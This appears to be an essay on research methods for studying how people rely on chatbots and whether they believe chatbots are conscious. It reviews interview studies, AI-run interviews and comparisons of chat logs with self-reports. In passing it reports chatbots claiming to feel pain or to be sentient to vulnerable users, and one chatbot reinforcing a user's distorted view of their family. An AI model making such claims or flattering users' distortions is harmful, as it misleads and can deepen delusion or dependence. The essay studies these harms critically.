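The survey itself also seems to have made at least two participants lose trust, because it included an example of a hallucination. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust". An example like this may also remind people to check a chatbot's answers.

Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so their large and varied sample doesn't make the results representative of people from similar cultures, though they argue that it does. A larger sample recruited through the same channels would have the same skew. The survey is more useful as a list of the rules people believe they follow.

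### What 16 students did with their answers

Lin and colleagues collected 50 annotated chats from 16 students. The chats covered essays, quizzes, programming, projects and searches for information.

How much the students relied on the chatbot depended on the task and the deadline. Four of the five who used it to solve quizzes admitted that they copied the answers when time was short and never looked at them again. With enough time, all five preferred to work through the reasoning, partly because they couldn't use a chatbot in the exam. In programming projects, six of nine students copied the code, ran it, gave the chatbot any error messages and repeated this until the program worked. But most of those who used chatbots to plan projects treated the suggestions as ideas to adapt. A general question such as "How much do you rely on ChatGPT?" would not have revealed these differences.

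It is harder to say how much of this was overreliance, because Lin and colleagues didn't check whether the chatbots' answers were right. Running the code is a real check, but it won't catch a program that runs without errors and gives the wrong result. Most students who had a chatbot write their essays copied the text with small edits. Some of these edits corrected false data or citations, but students also made edits to avoid AI detectors. Two said they used chatbots for writing because they wanted to think as little as possible. Their instructors may object, but these students weren't giving up any thinking they had wanted to do themselves.

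The method also produced little evidence about passages students had rejected, because they marked the ones they had copied or learned from. A researcher interested in underreliance would have to ask about the rejected passages too.

### Interviews conducted by a chatbot

Lin and colleagues spent about 24 hours in sessions with their 16 students. At that rate, interviewing 80,000 people would take about 120,000 hours. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has tried to avoid this problem by having Claude conduct the interviews.

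Anthropic says its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, works in three steps. First, researchers set the goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews each participant in writing and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, the tool looks for themes and quotations, and researchers help check and interpret them.

Anthropic (2025) first tested the tool on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, in interviews of 10 to 15 minutes. Fewer than 10% of the scientists raised concerns about losing skills. All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One musician said, "I hate to admit it, but the plugin has most of the ...". An answer key can't detect this kind of overreliance, because the problem is that the musician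 gave up control they had wanted to keep.

In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of Claude.ai to take part in a larger study, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did so within a week. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports the results. Claude sorted the transcripts by what people hoped for and feared, and by whether they spoke from experience:

| Harm | Raised it | Had seen it | Only expected it |
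|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence on AI | 12% | 5% | 7% |

One heavy AI user in the United States said, "I don't think as much as I used to." A South Korean interviewee felt guilty about earning excellent grades by memorizing AI's answers. People who valued AI's emotional support were about three times as likely as others to worry about depending on it.

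The 8% could include people who had seen a loss of thinking skills only in someone else, so it isn't the share of Claude users who have lost thinking skills themselves. Teachers and academics were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to report seeing this, presumably in their students. The main question about concerns was whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's hopes or values, not whether they relied on it too much. An overreliant user who hadn't noticed the problem would have had no reason to mention it.

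### How good are AI interviewers?

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that a chatbot can collect interview data but can't do what they consider qualitative inquiry. They say an AI interviewer carries out fixed instructions and doesn't notice tone and manner and change course, as a human interviewer does. They add that it has no life history to help it understand what people mean, and can't reflect on how its own assumptions affect the interview.

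The first objection is partly testable. Geiecke and Jaravel had eight doctoral students in sociology grade transcripts from four kinds of interview, without telling them which kind each came from. A grade of 3 meant the interviewer did as well as an average human expert would have, and a 5 meant as well as the best human expert would have.

| Interviewer | Compared with experts using text chat | Compared with experts face to face |
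|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average is based on only 15 to 17 grades, so most of the differences between humans and AI could be due to chance. The clearest difference is that human interviewers did better face to face than by typing. Matching a human in a text chat therefore doesn't show that an AI interviewer is as good as a human face to face.

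The same caution applies to *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but non-expert human about times they had needed help with their studies. The AI asked an average of 31 questions and the humans asked 14, and students wrote 65% more in total to the AI. The answers were about equally specific (3.6 out of 5 with the AI and 3.8 with humans), although the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. The AI was a small model run on the researchers' own computers, so current models would probably do better.

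Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by humans did. Guven and colleagues can't say why. The AI may have asked too many repetitive questions, or students may have found it easier to refuse a machine. In an interview about reliance, the skipped questions could easily be the most revealing.

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes a trade-off in which people disclose things more easily when no human is listening, but tell less detailed stories. A bot might therefore suit a question such as "Have you ever submitted a chatbot's answer without reading it?" It suits the rest of the interview guide less well, because the interviewer needs the details of what happened.

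These studies don't resolve the objection about shared experience, and none of them tested whether people told the truth. A sociologist can recognize a good follow-up question in a transcript, but can't tell from it whether a student who said "I checked the sources" really checked them.

### When the interviewer is the product

A further problem with Anthropic's larger study is that the company's chatbot interviewed the company's own customers about AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who had found Claude valuable enough to keep using, and that the interview asked about their hopes before their concerns. Both probably made the answers more positive. In its first test, Anthropic also found that people's descriptions of their AI use didn't match its usage data, though the mismatch has several possible reasons.

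Some interviewees treated the interviewer as the Claude they already knew. A South Korean user described talking to Claude instead of repairing a strained friendship, and told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." Others may have been less willing to tell a companion that they needed it too much.

Overreliance could also distort the interview directly, because someone who habitually accepts Claude's answers may accept its wording of their own views. A student in Japan told the interviewer that it felt as if Claude was deciding where to draw the line, and that even what they had just said "doesn't feel like my own opinion". If the interviewer summarizes such a person's views and asks whether the summary is right, a yes is very weak evidence that it is. In the first test, 97.6% of the professionals rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of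 7, but this isn't reassuring either, because people can be very satisfied with a conversation in which a chatbot has misunderstood them.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, and it uses the answers as product feedback to improve its models. It decided what to ask, and Claude classified the answers. If Claude tends to miss a certain kind of dependence, it may miss it both in the conversation and in the analysis. Cotter and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't publish the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in the larger study, so outsiders can't easily check for leading questions.

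But the interviewees did criticize Claude, sometimes severely. One said that it had reinforced a distorted view of their family and "should have been more critical of me". Anthropic published that comment and released the transcripts from the first 1,250 interviews so that other researchers can analyse them. The study is good evidence that some users worry about dependence, and it describes their experiences vividly, but it is poor evidence of how many users are dependent.

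To test how much the interviewer affects users' answers, an independent team could randomly assign Claude users to be interviewed by Claude, by another company's model under a neutral name, or by a human with no connection to Anthropic. All three would use the same interview guide, and the team would compare how many people in each group described acting on a wrong answer or handing over a decision they had meant to make themselves. The team would also need to recruit former users outside Claude.ai. Anthropic's invitation appeared as a pop-up inside Claude.ai, so people who had stopped using Claude because they felt too dependent on it would not have seen it.

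## Interviewing users about what they think the chatbot is

An open chat log helps an interviewer find out what somebody did with a chatbot's answer, but it helps much less with what they mean when they say, "It understands me." They may only be using a figure of speech, or playing along with a character. They may be unsure but think it safest to treat the chatbot as if it understood. Or they may be certain that somebody is there. The transcript reads the same in each case, so the interviewer has to ask further questions to find out which one applies.

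### Ten attitudes behind the same words

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that might lead someone to say that a chatbot is conscious, and orders them along three dimensions. The first is commitment, which can be practical (being ready to say that the chatbot is conscious) or epistemic (treating the claim as true in one's own reasoning and decisions, and keeping to it despite contrary evidence). The second is whether the attitude is a belief, and the third is whether it departs from rational and healthy thinking.

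| Attitude | Example | Does the person treat it as true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic pretence | A company advertises a chatbot that "cares", but states on another page that it isn't sentient | No |
| 2. Conformist affirmation | A survey respondent gives the answer that seems to be expected | No |
| 3. Allegiance affirmation | A member of a fan forum says it out of loyalty to the group | No |
| 4. Imaginative affirmation | A user enjoys the chatbot as they would a cartoon character | Only in imagination |
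| 5. Acceptance | Someone who is unsure treats the chatbot as conscious in case it is | As a working assumption |
| 6. In-between belief | Someone sincerely says it, but links chatbots with words like "unaware" in a reaction-time test | Partly |
| 7. Unbiased belief | A first-time user infers it from the humanlike replies, and would reconsider if they learned more | Yes |
| 8. Biased belief | A user explains away contrary evidence because the belief is comforting | Yes |
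| 9. Non-bizarre delusion | A user stays certain that the chatbot loves them, whatever the evidence, and their marriage ends over it | Yes |
| 10. Bizarre delusion | A user is convinced that the chatbot is a conscious, godlike being, and their life falls apart | Yes |

The list runs roughly from low to high on all three dimensions, but the dimensions don't always rise together. Someone with an unbiased belief is more rational than someone with a biased one but less committed in Peters's sense, because they would give the belief up.

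Peters mentions figurative statements but doesn't include them among the ten, though interviewers will certainly encounter them. In *8bit-GPT* (Sheta, 2025), 15 people chatted with a language model on an old Macintosh and then gave short interviews. One was willing to use human terms "for the sake of linguistic simplicity" while holding that the system is "fundamentally just math". This person was speaking figuratively, not pretending or trying to please anyone.

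The taxonomy also covers only people who say that a chatbot is conscious, so it leaves out anyone who believes it but is too embarrassed to say so.

Ten categories are probably too many for an hour's interview. In-between belief is hard to identify without an indirect test, and telling one kind of delusion from another requires a clinician. It seems more realistic to sort statements into figures of speech, things said for social reasons, play, working assumptions, beliefs open to evidence and beliefs closed to it. Coders also need a "can't tell" category, which they will probably use often.

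### Follow-up questions

The interviewer can start by asking about a word the participant has used, such as "What do you mean by 'understands'?" Many people will say only that the chatbot gives relevant answers or remembers what they told it last week, which isn't a claim about consciousness. If the participant means more than this, four further questions help establish how seriously they mean it.

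| What the interviewer wants to know | Possible question | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person draw consequences from the claim? | "Does that make a difference to how you treat it?" | People also treat a chatbot well out of habit, or just in case |
| Do they hold it outside the conversation? | "What do you think is going on with it when the app is closed?" | Someone who is playing may answer in character |
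| Have they acted on it at a cost? | "Have you ever changed a plan because of that?" | They may have done it for their own sake |
| Would they give it up? | "Has anything ever made you doubt it? What did you make of that?" | They may never have met any good evidence against it |

An interviewee may answer yes to the question about consequences out of either belief or acceptance. Someone who never insults a chatbot may think it has feelings, or may think there is a 5% chance that it does and see no harm in being polite. Asking "How likely do you think that is?" should usually distinguish the two.

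The question about the closed app comes from Krueger and Roberts (2024), who argue in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* that users engage in make-believe that gives the chatbot a life of its own, including things it does while nobody is looking. A user who says "She's at work" may therefore be telling a story. The interviewer can ask, "Is that part of the story you have together, or what you think is really happening?" This question offers only two answers, so it should come late in the interview.

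Actions are better evidence of a belief than words only if the person would have acted differently without it. Many people who regard a chatbot as a machine would still give up an evening to talk to it, as others do for a video game. The interviewer therefore needs to find out whose interests the person had in mind. Someone who says "I stayed in because I'd have missed her" is giving their own feelings as the reason, while someone who says "I stayed in because she'd have been lonely" is giving concern for the chatbot.

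None of these questions prevents people from answering out of loyalty or to please the interviewer. It may help to tell participants at the start that the study has no preferred answer, and to ask how they describe the chatbot to a friend who doesn't use one.

### Two users who say the same thing

Suppose that Nadia and Owen both use a companion chatbot called Juno, and both tell an interviewer, "She understands me." Their answers to further questions might still differ widely.

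| Interviewer's question | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you mean by 'understands'?" | "She gets what I'm saying, even when I put it badly." | "She feels it when I'm low. I don't have to tell her." |
| "What do you think is going on with Juno when the app is closed?" | "She's reading Russian novels, apparently. I always ask which one." | "She waits for me." |
| "Is that part of the story you have together, or what you think is really happening?" | "Oh, the story. Nothing happens when it's closed." | "It's what happens." |
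| "Have you ever changed a plan because of that?" | "No. I forgot about her for most of August." | "I didn't go to Spain with my brother. There's no signal there." |
| "What worried you about going?" | (Not asked) | "She'd have had a week of nobody." |
| "Has anything ever made you doubt it?" | "There's nothing to doubt. It's a program, and it cheers me up." | "She told me once she has no feelings. They make her say that." |

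Nadia's talk about novels is imaginative affirmation. She drops the story as soon as the interviewer asks, and Juno's supposed life has no effect on her plans. She probably meant her opening statement literally, but it was only about how well Juno responds to what she types.

Owen believes that Juno has experiences. He holds this belief outside the conversation too, and he gave up a holiday for Juno's sake. It is less clear whether his belief is biased. He dismissed the only contrary evidence he mentioned, which suggests bias, but companies do influence what their chatbots say about themselves, so his explanation isn't absurd. The interviewer could ask what would convince him that he was wrong. If he can think of something, "belief, openness to evidence unclear" would be a fair code. If he says that nothing could, that suggests his belief is closed to evidence. Neither answer would justify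 calling him delusional after only a few questions.

### How much of this talk is make-believe?

Several philosophers think most users are more like Nadia than Owen. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, Tom Roberts proposes that people talking with a chatbot often imagine or pretend that it has thoughts and experiences, as they do with characters in fiction. Unlike the reader of a novel, the user helps make up the fiction, appears in it, and can mix real events into it.

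This view is attractive mainly because it explains why people can be fond of a chatbot and yet treat it carelessly. According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, people have few qualms about restarting a chatbot or wiping its memory, and they don't worry that it is bored or lonely while they are away. This would be callous if they thought it could suffer, so it fits Roberts's claim that they know "little is at stake, morally speaking".

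Make-believe could also account for more practical conversations. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a fiction, and that people can learn about the world through that fiction. Similarly, someone can tell us where a town is by saying it lies on the heel of Italy, although Italy isn't a boot. On this view, a user who says "It told me the museum is closed on Mondays" can have learned something true without believing that anybody told them anything.

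Interviews can test Roberts's account because people who are pretending can normally say so when asked. A film-goer who cries when a character dies will agree that nobody died. There would be strong evidence against the account if many users insisted, outside the conversation, that the chatbot really has feelings, or if they made sacrifices for its sake. Crying over a deleted chatbot wouldn't be strong evidence, because the user has lost something they enjoyed. A defender could reply that people sometimes pretend without realizing it, but if that reply can explain away any answer a user gives, users' agreement with the account isn't evidence for it either.

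Roberts's claim is about what people tend to do, so a handful of users like Owen wouldn't refute it. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask a broad sample of users questions like those above and count the answers.

Even if the account is right about most users, pretending isn't always safe. Roberts warns that a friendly fictional character may persuade people of things that are false or unethical. Someone could pretend that a chatbot is a wise friend and then actually follow its advice about a mortgage. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) likewise argues that the idea of make-believe offers insights but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns about these chatbots.

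### From survey answers to interviews

An early study shows why ratings alone aren't enough to establish what people mean. In *Do You Mind?* (Scott, Niess and colleagues, 2023), 100 workers on the website Mechanical Turk watched a short video of the voice assistant Alexa, a robot vacuum cleaner or GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. They rated how conscious the system was from 0 to 10 and completed sentences such as "I know something is conscious when it..." The researchers counted a rating of 2 or more as attributing some consciousness. Sixty-three people gave such a rating, including more than half of those who had seen the vacuum cleaner.

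The written answers make that figure look doubtful. Scott and colleagues quote five participants who dismissed the system they had seen as "just a robot" or "just an appliance". But in the published ratings, four of these five gave it a 2 or more, and one gave the vacuum cleaner a 6. They may have been careless, or they may have thought that reacting to furniture is a low grade of consciousness. Researchers can't ask them which through an online form. Scott and colleagues presented the survey as a first step and recommended following it up with interviews.

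### Attachment without belief

In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, a chatbot that its makers market as a companion, and held 30 in-depth interviews with heavy users of these chatbots. Survey participants had to have used one of the chatbots for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers describe a tension they call bounded personhood, in which people formed deep attachments to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

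This fits the make-believe account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people can become attached to something without pretending it is a person. The interviewees also struggled to reconcile their relationships with social norms. Someone who feels judged for spending every evening with Replika has a good reason to say that they don't think it is sentient. An interviewer can reduce some of this pressure by mentioning that users hold many different views on whether it is.

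Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, and the answers clarify what people may be granting and denying chatbots. The participants divided empathy into five parts. Understanding someone, sharing their feelings and caring about them were internal, while expressing empathy and helping were outward behavior.

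Participants could find a chatbot's understanding, expression and help meaningful, but most said that it couldn't share their feelings or really care. They said it understood them when it remembered details, asked perceptive questions or did more than repeat their words. One participant described a kind of make-believe, saying that you can "fake yourself into believing that they really do have empathy" because it is more comforting.

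Participants also reported telling chatbots more sensitive things because the chatbots seemed to understand them and were helpful. Confiding in a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that somebody thinks it cares, though doing so may harm their privacy.

The question guide is worth studying for its order:

1. People define empathy in their own words.
2. They say what it would mean for a chatbot to have it.
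3. They answer, "What similarities and differences do you think there are between human and AI empathy?"
4. They describe an interaction in which a chatbot seemed empathic, and what gave them that impression.
5. They say when they would and wouldn't want empathy from a chatbot.

Asking for a definition first suited Cao and colleagues, who wanted to know what people mean by "empathy". For a study of beliefs about the chatbot's mind, the fourth step would be better placed first, because people who have just listed the differences between humans and AI may describe their own experience more sceptically. Asking about differences also invites people to name some, which may partly explain why most participants drew such a clear line. Recruitment could have biased the answers in the opposite direction, because the researchers advertised a study of empathy in chatbots and accepted only people who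 had perceived it. The sample therefore leaves out anyone who finds the idea silly.

### Women who use Replika

*Wild dreams and small routines* (Depounti and Natale, 2025) describes users who are harder to classify. The researchers recruited 20 women from online Replika communities and interviewed them in late 2023, mostly by video call. All of them opened the app at least once a day. The interviewer first asked the women about themselves and how they used the app, then about features and typical conversations, and finally about what they thought Replika was. This order suits a study of beliefs because the questions most likely to embarrass people come last.

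Some answers were plainly playful. Melissa (the names are pseudonyms) enjoyed hearing about her Replika's job, "which I know is fictional". Other users wavered. Jessica said she knew her Replika was an AI but called it "semi-sentient" because it gave answers she hadn't typed in herself. María thought hers was conscious, and added, "I'm not delusional. It is kind of embarrassing". Her embarrassment suggests that users with similar beliefs may keep quiet about them.

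Cynthia's case most clearly challenges the make-believe account. When the company introduced new filters in February 2023, her Replika told her that it felt pain. She said she was shocked because "I don't want to cause him pain", and she thought that Replikas have feelings but have to deny it. She was concerned for the chatbot's own sake, which Roberts says people generally aren't. But she also acknowledged that it might have been making things up, and that she might be wrong. She may hold a belief that is still open to evidence, or something between belief and play. To tell which, an interviewer would need to know whether her concern ever changed what she did.

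Depounti and Natale explain such wavering with the idea of a "low-intensity myth", a story that lets people entertain large questions without committing to an answer. A user can wonder whether her Replika is a new species and, later that day, ask it what to cook instead of paneer. If an interviewer made her choose between "conscious" and "not conscious", she would give an answer that she didn't hold before the interview. The researchers don't report how many of the 20 women held each view. They also recruited all of them from fan communities, where loyalty to the group might encourage some kinds of talk.

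Replika's standard disclaimer that it is an AI and has no feelings seems to have backfired with some of these women. Cynthia took it as a sign of oppression. Shanae concluded that Replikas used to have emotions and had lost them through updates. We can't tell from 20 devoted users how the disclaimer affects everyone else, but an interviewer who tries to correct a belief by stating the facts may also get an unintended result.

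### Accounts from people in crisis

Some people have been hospitalised or have lost a job or a marriage after conversations with a chatbot. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 written accounts of such harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90.

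Two clinicians read each account and coded what it described, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged that delusions were present in 102 accounts (55%). The most common theme in those 102 was a belief that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47. The two kinds of account differed a great deal:

| Coded as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
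| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |

Morrin and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who have lost insight, meaning they can't recognize their own beliefs as signs of illness, are less likely to report those beliefs as a problem. And relatives may write mainly about the most severe and visible cases.

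The choice of questions on the forms probably matters too. The form for relatives didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, and few relatives mentioned any. It did ask about isolation, and it also asked, "Did they express that the AI was conscious, alive, or a real person?" Relatives could answer yes, no or not sure. That question has the same weakness as the opening statement from Nadia and Owen. A husband could truthfully answer yes because his wife says of her chatbot, "He's so alive today". Only she could explain what she meant, and she may be too ill to explain or may have changed her mind since.

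The idea may have come from the chatbots. In 28 of the first-hand accounts, the writer reported that the chatbot had claimed to be conscious or sentient. The coders found a belief in AI consciousness in only 16 first-hand accounts, so they recorded the chatbot's claim without such a belief in at least 12. Those writers may have rejected the claim or not said whether they believed it.

The coders agreed moderately well. For belief in AI consciousness, they gave the same code in 91.4% of accounts, with a kappa of 0.64, which implies that they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. For delusions, agreement was 70.8% and kappa was 0.52. Morrin and colleagues think this may be because a short account written afterwards doesn't always reveal how convinced the person was, or whether they tested the belief against reality. Follow-up questions in an interview are largely meant to find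 out these things. If trained clinicians often disagree about such accounts, an interviewer without clinical training shouldn't diagnose a participant.

People chose to send these accounts to a group for people harmed by chatbots, so we can't use them to estimate how common such harm is. We also can't use them to determine whether believing a chatbot is conscious makes delusions more likely. The belief appeared in 46% of the accounts with delusions, but there was no comparison group. If 46% of all heavy users held the same belief, the figure would not show a connection.

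Hindsight can also distort these accounts. People who have been through a crisis look for an explanation, and news reports about "AI psychosis" offer one. A woman whose brother stopped sleeping and began talking to ChatGPT all night may remember the chatbot as the cause of his crisis, although the sleeplessness could have come first. The accounts are still useful because they show what families and patients have seen, including things that a survey of ordinary users would miss. Morrin and colleagues present them as an early warning rather than as evidence of cause.

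### Asking without strengthening the belief

Leading questions are especially risky here, since "Do you think it loves you?" may give a lonely person the idea. It is safer to wait until participants mention feelings or consciousness, then repeat their words, as in "You said she waits for you. Can you tell me more about that?" It is also safer to call the chatbot by its name, Juno, because Owen may hear "she" as agreement and "it" as a correction.

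If interviewers have to ask every participant about consciousness, they should ask near the end and word the question so that participants can answer no as easily as yes. For example, they could say, "Some people think chatbots like this have experiences, some think they don't, and some have never thought about it. What about you?"

Interviewers should ask what participants have already done because of a belief, instead of asking about hypothetical sacrifices. A question like "Would you leave your husband for him?" could encourage a participant who might do it. Participants also should not ask the chatbot during the interview whether it is conscious, because it might answer yes and the study would then have given them new evidence. For the same reason, a chatbot is a poor interviewer on this subject.

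Arguing is also a mistake, because it turns the interview into a debate and may make participants hold their beliefs more firmly. Peters adds that believing a chatbot is conscious can help some isolated or grieving people cope, so abruptly taking that belief away might harm them, although delusions can do people far more harm than good. If a participant asks what the interviewer thinks, the interviewer can promise to answer after the last question, and then say truthfully that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious.

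Believing that a chatbot is conscious isn't in itself a reason to refer someone to a doctor. María had an unusual belief, but she also had a daily routine and a sense of how she sounded to other people. Peters advises referring people to mental-health experts when their belief appears delusional, especially if it might lead to serious harm. An interviewer can't establish that a belief is delusional, so it makes sense to go by how the person is doing. Warning signs include going without sleep, talking to the chatbot for most of the day or night, cutting off family and friends, and believing they are in danger or have a mission that only the chatbot understands.

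If several of these come up, the interviewer should stop asking the research questions, ask how the person is coping and whether anyone close to them knows, and help them contact a doctor or a mental-health service. The interviewer should not probe the belief further to code it more accurately. If a participant talks about suicide or hurting someone, or says the chatbot is urging them to do either, the interviewer should end the interview, stay with them or keep them on the line, and get emergency help.

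Before the first interview, the team needs a clinician who has agreed to be on call and a consent form which explains that confidentiality has limits when somebody is in danger. For video interviews, the interviewer also needs to know where the participant is, because emergency numbers differ between countries. Depounti and Natale's participants, for example, lived in the United States, Europe and elsewhere.

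## Checking what people say against what they do

ChatGPT and Claude let users download their conversations, so researchers can compare what people say about their chatbot use with a record of it. The two often disagree, but that doesn't always mean people were wrong about themselves, because the record may measure something slightly different from what they were asked about.

### Fifty-two people and their chat histories

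Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied personal questions that have no answer key, such as whether to leave a job. Someone who asks a chatbot, "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" wants a judgement. Someone who asks how different people might see the boundary wants help in reaching their own. The researchers describe the first kind of request as using the chatbot as an oracle. They defined four oracle roles and a non-oracle alternative to each:

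| Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|
| Interpreter: explains why someone thinks, feels or acts as they do | Contextualizer: suggests several possible explanations |
| Evaluator: judges whether something is right or appropriate | Deliberator: gives information for making a judgement |
| Decision-maker: decides what the user should do | Strategist: helps the user think through options |
| Ghost-writer: decides what to say, or writes it | Editor: improves the user's own text |

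The 52 participants were Americans who regularly asked ChatGPT or Claude personal questions. They first said which of the eight roles they had used AI for in the past six months and ranked those roles by how often they had used them. They then uploaded their chat histories to a website, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each message one of the eight labels or marked it as irrelevant. The histories contained 140,834 messages, of which 30,645 fitted one of the roles.

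Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Pure guessing among eight roles would produce six or seven correct answers. The mistakes also leaned in one direction:

| | Oracle roles | Non-oracle roles |
|---|---|---|
| In the person's actual top three, but ranked in their bottom three or left out | 49% | 19% |
| In the person's reported top three, but actually in their bottom three | 12% | 40% |

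Someone who ranked all eight roles at random would put any given role in the bottom three 37.5% of the time. This comparison is rough because participants could leave roles out, but it suggests that their rankings contained little information about how often they asked for judgements. Across the group, Decision-maker came first in the messages and third in the self-reports. Deliberator came second to last in the messages and second in the self-reports.

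The gap was almost the same when Cheng and colleagues counted only the past six months, so forgetting old conversations doesn't explain it. The gap widened (58% against 22%) when they left out the two writing roles.

### Did people and the classifier mean the same thing?

Cheng and colleagues described each role in plain language to reduce misunderstanding, but they acknowledge that participants may still have understood the roles differently from the classifier. This matters because Gemini classified the messages from their wording alone, while the participants knew why they had sent them. Suppose Priya has already chosen a flat and asks ChatGPT, "Which of these two should I take?" to see whether it mentions anything she has missed. Gemini would probably label this as a request for a decision, but Priya would correctly report that the chatbot helped her think through her options.

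The survey's description of the Deliberator role was also broad. "Help me get more information to make a judgment" could include looking up visa rules or comparing the batteries of two phones. The classifier would leave out most such questions because they are factual. This could partly explain why people ranked the role so high but Gemini found it so rarely.

The survey's wording also didn't specify what people should count. If someone asks about 30 jackets in one evening, the classifier may count 30 requests for a decision, while the person may remember a single conversation.

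Finally, the classifier, Gemini, made mistakes. Two expert annotators labelled 219 messages and agreed with Gemini on 72% and 74% of them. Its Interpreter labels were especially poor, and one annotator accepted 30% of them and the other 47%. Gemini was better at telling oracle requests from the rest, and both annotators accepted 78% of its oracle labels. One annotator found 16 non-oracle requests that Gemini had labelled as oracle requests and 13 oracle requests that it had labelled as something else. The other annotator found 11 and 12. Since these mistakes roughly balance, they probably don't explain why people's self-reports leaned so strongly one way.

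Cheng and colleagues suggest that future studies ask participants to label a sample of their own messages with what they intended. If participants did this before seeing Gemini's labels, researchers could find out how often people like Priya really wanted a decision.

### What the 92% agreed with

After the website analysed their messages, participants saw charts of their use with examples from their own conversations. Of the 52 participants, 92% agreed the results accurately reflected how they used AI, and 35 expressed surprise in written comments. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

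People's agreement is some evidence that the results were accurate, because they saw some of their own messages next to the labels and could have noticed glaring mistakes. However, they saw only a few examples out of hundreds or thousands. The charts also showed how much they talked about work, relationships and other topics. People could easily recognize this information, and may have called the results accurate mainly for that reason.

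The descriptions of the roles had changed too. The survey had described the Deliberator role as getting more information, but the website called it "Lay out my options". Someone could accept the website's figure for this role and still have answered the survey's question correctly.

Surprise makes the agreement harder to interpret. A surprised participant had believed something different a few minutes earlier, then accepted the AI's analysis. They may have learned something true about themselves, or they may have assumed that an analysis of their whole chat history had to be right. Either way, they accepted an AI's judgement about their lives, which is the behaviour the study was investigating.

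To separate these explanations, researchers could show some participants charts with the oracle and non-oracle percentages swapped, and tell them the truth immediately afterwards. If 90% also called the swapped charts accurate, the original 92% would be almost no evidence that the labels are correct, but if only 20% did, it would be strong evidence. People probably underestimate how often they ask chatbots for judgements, but the size of the error is still uncertain.

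Even a perfect count of these requests wouldn't measure overreliance. Cheng and colleagues didn't record whether people followed the advice, and someone can ask a chatbot for a decision and then ignore it. People may also be happy to leave some decisions to it. Twenty-three of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 said they used it less than they would like.

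### Assisting with work or doing it

Anthropic made a similar comparison using interviews its chatbot conducted with professionals. 65% of participants said AI mainly assisted them with their work, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In the company's analysis of Claude conversations, AI assisted in 47% of tasks and did the work itself in 49%.

Professionals may exaggerate their own contribution, but that is only one of the explanations Anthropic lists for the difference between what interviewees said and how people used Claude. Self-reports may be inaccurate in other ways, the interviewees and the Claude users were different groups, and people may use other chatbots for other tasks or rework Claude's output after the conversation ends.

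The two sets of figures also count different things. The interviews give a percentage of people, while the usage data give a percentage of tasks. Suppose 100 professionals each use AI for the same number of tasks:

| Professionals | Tasks in which AI assists | Tasks that AI does itself |
|---|---|---|
| 65 who mainly use it for assistance | 60% | 40% |
| 35 who mainly have it do the work | 25% | 75% |
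| All 100 | 48% | 52% |

Even if everyone here described their main use correctly, the results would look almost exactly like Anthropic's, so the comparison isn't evidence that anyone misreported. Cheng and colleagues' study is more informative because it compared each person's answers with that person's messages.

### Trust and the decision to check

The quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues also recorded what the same people said and did. Participants installed a browser extension that logged which pages they opened while answering the six questions. Most of the 199 participants did the same thing for every question, with 82 always opening at least one ordinary web page (not an AI tool) and 63 never opening one.

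The researchers also sorted people's written explanations of how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. They consider the two sets of results consistent, but the groups differ a lot in size:

| | Written explanations | Ordinary web pages opened |
|---|---|---|
| Always checked | 33 | 82 |
| Checked in some cases | 115 | 54 |
| Never checked, or didn't mention checking | 51 | 63 |

Fewer people said they always checked than actually did, probably because the question was about trust rather than how often they had checked. If they had been trying to look careful, we would expect the reverse. Someone who searched the web every time might write, "If the search results disagreed, I went with those", which sounds like occasional checking. The record of pages may also be incomplete, since participants could remove pages from it or use a second browser.

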